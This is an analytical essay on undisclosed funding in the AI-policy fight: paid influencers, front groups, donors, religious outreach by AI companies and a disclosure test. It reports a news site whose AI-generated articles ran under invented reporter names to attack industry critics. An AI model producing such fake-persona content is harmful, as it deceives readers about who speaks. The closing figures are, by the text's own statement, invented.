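A sponsor may pay religious groups, influencers or journalists, or set up a front organisation that campaigns under its own name without advertising its sponsor. A message is deceptive if the audience would have taken it differently had it known about the sponsor, not simply because someone paid for it.

Several cases involve Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future. The newsletter Obsolete quotes Taylor Lorenz's WIRED investigation, which found marketing agencies offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's AI progress as a threat. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group hostile to the industry, adds that the agencies cultivated "left-of-center" influencers.

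Right-wing influencers seem to have had similar offers. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) concludes that more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to link to articles, most of which favoured the industry. Most of the posts showed no sign of sponsorship, though one called itself an advertisement and named Build American AI. The links went through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays people by the click. This is good evidence of payment, but it usually doesn't reveal the client. Three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI, so some of the money may have come from the industry's critics.

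Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode received an email from a reporter called Michael Chen at a news site. According to Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, nobody of that name could be linked to the site. It ran AI-generated articles attacking the industry's critics and had links to Targeted Victory, a firm that works for Leading the Future. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the site without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract.

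OpenAI denies any corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI, and says it has funded neither. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have given millions to Leading the Future, which OpenAI says they did in a personal capacity. The publication Obsolete reports that the director of Build American AI called OpenAI a funder in a text message, which OpenAI disputes. One of OpenAI's leaders is known to pay for this campaign, but it has not been established that the company does.

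OpenAI's support for the child-safety coalition is better documented. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that advises parents, announced on 9 January that it and OpenAI were jointly backing a measure to protect children from AI. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state filing made in Sacramento that month, gave the coalition's name with the words "sponsored by OpenAI". The groups that received the emails in March could have found the sponsor by searching public records, but few people do that before answering an email, so the filing did not help them.

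Groups that warn about AI have concealed funding too. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated in April 2026 that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs. Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top issue in AI policy, but its legal form allows it to keep donors' names secret. The industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, names all its donors, although Build American AI conceals its donors.

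Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who gave $500,000 openly, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard" and that he wanted to counteract the industry's spending. This explains why a group might not want to give up methods its opponents use, but it doesn't help a voter who wants to know who paid. The sums have since grown. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, and the filings Koltai examined show about $24 million going from it to the super PACs.

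Humans First, a campaign with conservative leaders, is harder to judge. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter, had become the conservative face of a movement that effective altruists launched. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated what became Humans First in January 2026. It adds that, according to NBC, the center "incubated" the group and gave it an initial loan. But Joe Allen, a colleague of Bannon's, says he had been discussing the idea with the center since the previous summer, so he was evidently more than a hired spokesman. Still, conservatives who donate to Humans First might want to know that a San Francisco nonprofit helped start it.

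Safety groups also pay popular video makers to reach more people. ControlAI, a British campaign group, had just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, while an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored had 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for video makers, required them to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society.

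Hank Green, SciShow's presenter, answered that he wants his viewers to hear a range of views and that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". This is a strong defence, because a sponsor buying his opinion would have wanted him to express a different view.

News organisations face the same problem. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that a journalist on a fellowship paid for by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism wrote an NBC News story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits. The Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell, appeared in the story. NBC added a note about the connection only after OpenAI complained. Tarbell replied that it never directs coverage and that OpenAI hadn't addressed the facts. The story may have been accurate, but NBC should have included the note from the start.

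The Future of Life Institute publishes a list of its religious grants and forbids recipients from spending the money on lobbying or supporting candidates. One grant pays for small-group sessions in American evangelical churches. People at those sessions will probably never see the institute's website, so the session leaders should mention the grant.

In these cases both sides hid their donors, but only the industry's side was linked to invented people. But most of the investigators were critics of the industry, so they had less reason to look for fake accounts among its opponents.

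An accusation of hidden funding can itself be used to persuade people. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, describes David Sacks's claim that a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" is behind public dislike of AI. The dates don't fit this claim well, because most of the rise in concern since 2021 in Pew's surveys had happened by June 2025, when safety groups were only starting to pay video makers. Donors had already spent heavily on persuading institutions, which may have affected news coverage. But the AI industry has plenty of money too. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms, including Anthropic's contributions to the side that wants safeguards.

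### AI companies and the clergy

In spring 2026, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI met religious leaders in New York for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* lists Hindu, Baha'i, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint organisations among the participants. The organiser, the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, plans more meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi.

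A sceptic would say that the companies benefit from the clergy's good reputation and give up nothing. Brian Boyd, who works with American religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, said there was "some aspect of PR to it". But he also thought the companies were belatedly recognising a moral obligation, and he saw "an earnest questioning" among some of their staff. Boyd's employer is also trying to win over religious leaders, so he isn't a neutral judge of the companies' outreach.

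Rumman Chowdhury, the US science envoy for AI under President Biden, called the effort a distraction at best. Dylan Baker of DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, objected that clergy who discuss how to make AI ethical have already accepted that companies will build it. Baker wants people to ask whether companies should build it.

Joanna Shields, a former technology executive and British politician who helped to set up the meetings, defends them by arguing that regulation can't keep up and that religious leaders have long experience of looking after people's "moral safety". She believes most people building AI want to do it right, and she hopes the participants will agree on principles that companies will follow. Religious and ethical leaders helped Anthropic write its "constitution", a public document on how its Claude models should behave, but nobody outside the companies can easily tell how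 much the advice of such leaders has changed their products.

Companies could make their outreach easier to judge by publishing what each religious group asked for, what the company did about it and who paid for the travel. Suppose Sikh representatives asked for models that refuse to draw the gurus, since Sikhism's governing body has already forbidden such images. Publishing the request and then changing the model would be better evidence that the company had listened than a group photograph. Publishing a refusal with reasons would also be informative. Religious leaders could insist on being free to criticise the company afterwards, as Pope Leo was when Olah shared a stage with him.

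No study appears to have measured whether believers trust AI companies more after such meetings, or trust their own clergy less.

### Threats and violence

Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in April 2026, one of two attacks on him that month, according to LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026). Industry figures including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

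This doesn't establish that the book, or any other warning, caused the attack. An account in someone's name may not be theirs, and a person already inclined to violence may look for a subject that seems to justify it. Warnings may still have had some influence. Evidence either way would have to come from the attacker's own statements and a record of what the attacker read and when.

PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which quotes the statement, suggests that the attack may have been foreseeable, because advocates had raised the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn people's anger into politics. The essay offers this argument about strategy as a possibility rather than a finding.

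Some of the violent language may not have come from doomers. Obsolete describes an investigation by Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog, that connected Build American AI to an X account called "John Doomer". Two weeks before the attack on Altman, the account posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". If the connection is right, people on the industry's side were using the kind of language that Lehane blamed on their opponents. But there is no evidence that the attacker saw this post, so it can't explain the attack any better than the book can.

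### The disclosure test

A useful test for all these practices is whether the audience would still accept the message if it knew who paid, what the speaker left out and what the sender ultimately wants. Suppose a pastor gives a talk about chatbots and teenagers, then invites parents to sign a petition asking the state to require safety tests before companies release powerful AI systems. An AI-risk group has paid $5,000 for the slides and the pastor's time. Everything the pastor says about teenagers is true, but the talk would still fail the test if the parents would reject its message once they knew about the payment.

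| What parents would want to know | Honest version | Deceptive version |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | The pastor names the group and the sum at the start | The pastor thanks "some concerned parents" |
| What did the pastor leave out? | The pastor says that experts disagree about extinction and that some people think the law would do more harm than good | The pastor says the experts all agree |
| What does the group want? | The pastor says its main aim is to stop superintelligence and that the petition is a step towards that | The pastor says the petition is only about chatbots |

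If a local newspaper printed the full story the next week, parents who attended the honest talk would learn nothing important, but some who attended the deceptive one would want to withdraw their signatures.

No speaker can mention everything, so the second question needs a limit. A fair limit is that the pastor should disclose whatever he would be embarrassed for the parents to find out later. He should disclose that the money came from an AI-risk group even though some parents will then refuse to sign, perhaps out of prejudice. This test doesn't establish whether the warning is true, since a sponsor can disclose everything and still be wrong about AI.

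Researchers could put numbers on the test by randomly assigning listeners to learn about the sponsor and its aims either before the talk or after deciding whether to sign the petition. Suppose 46% of those told beforehand sign. In the other group, 58% sign, but only 30% of the whole group keep their names on the petition once they hear the facts. Telling listeners beforehand would then lower initial signatures by 12 percentage points, but telling them afterward would leave the campaign with a final share 16 points lower than if it had told them at the start.

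With these invented figures, if q is the chance of exposure, hiding the sponsor wins more signatures when

58 × (1 − q) + 30 × q > 46,

which is true whenever q is below about 43%. A campaigner who cared only about that evening's petition might take the risk. The sum leaves out the pastor, who has to face the same parents on Sunday, and any other group that later asks the church for a hearing.
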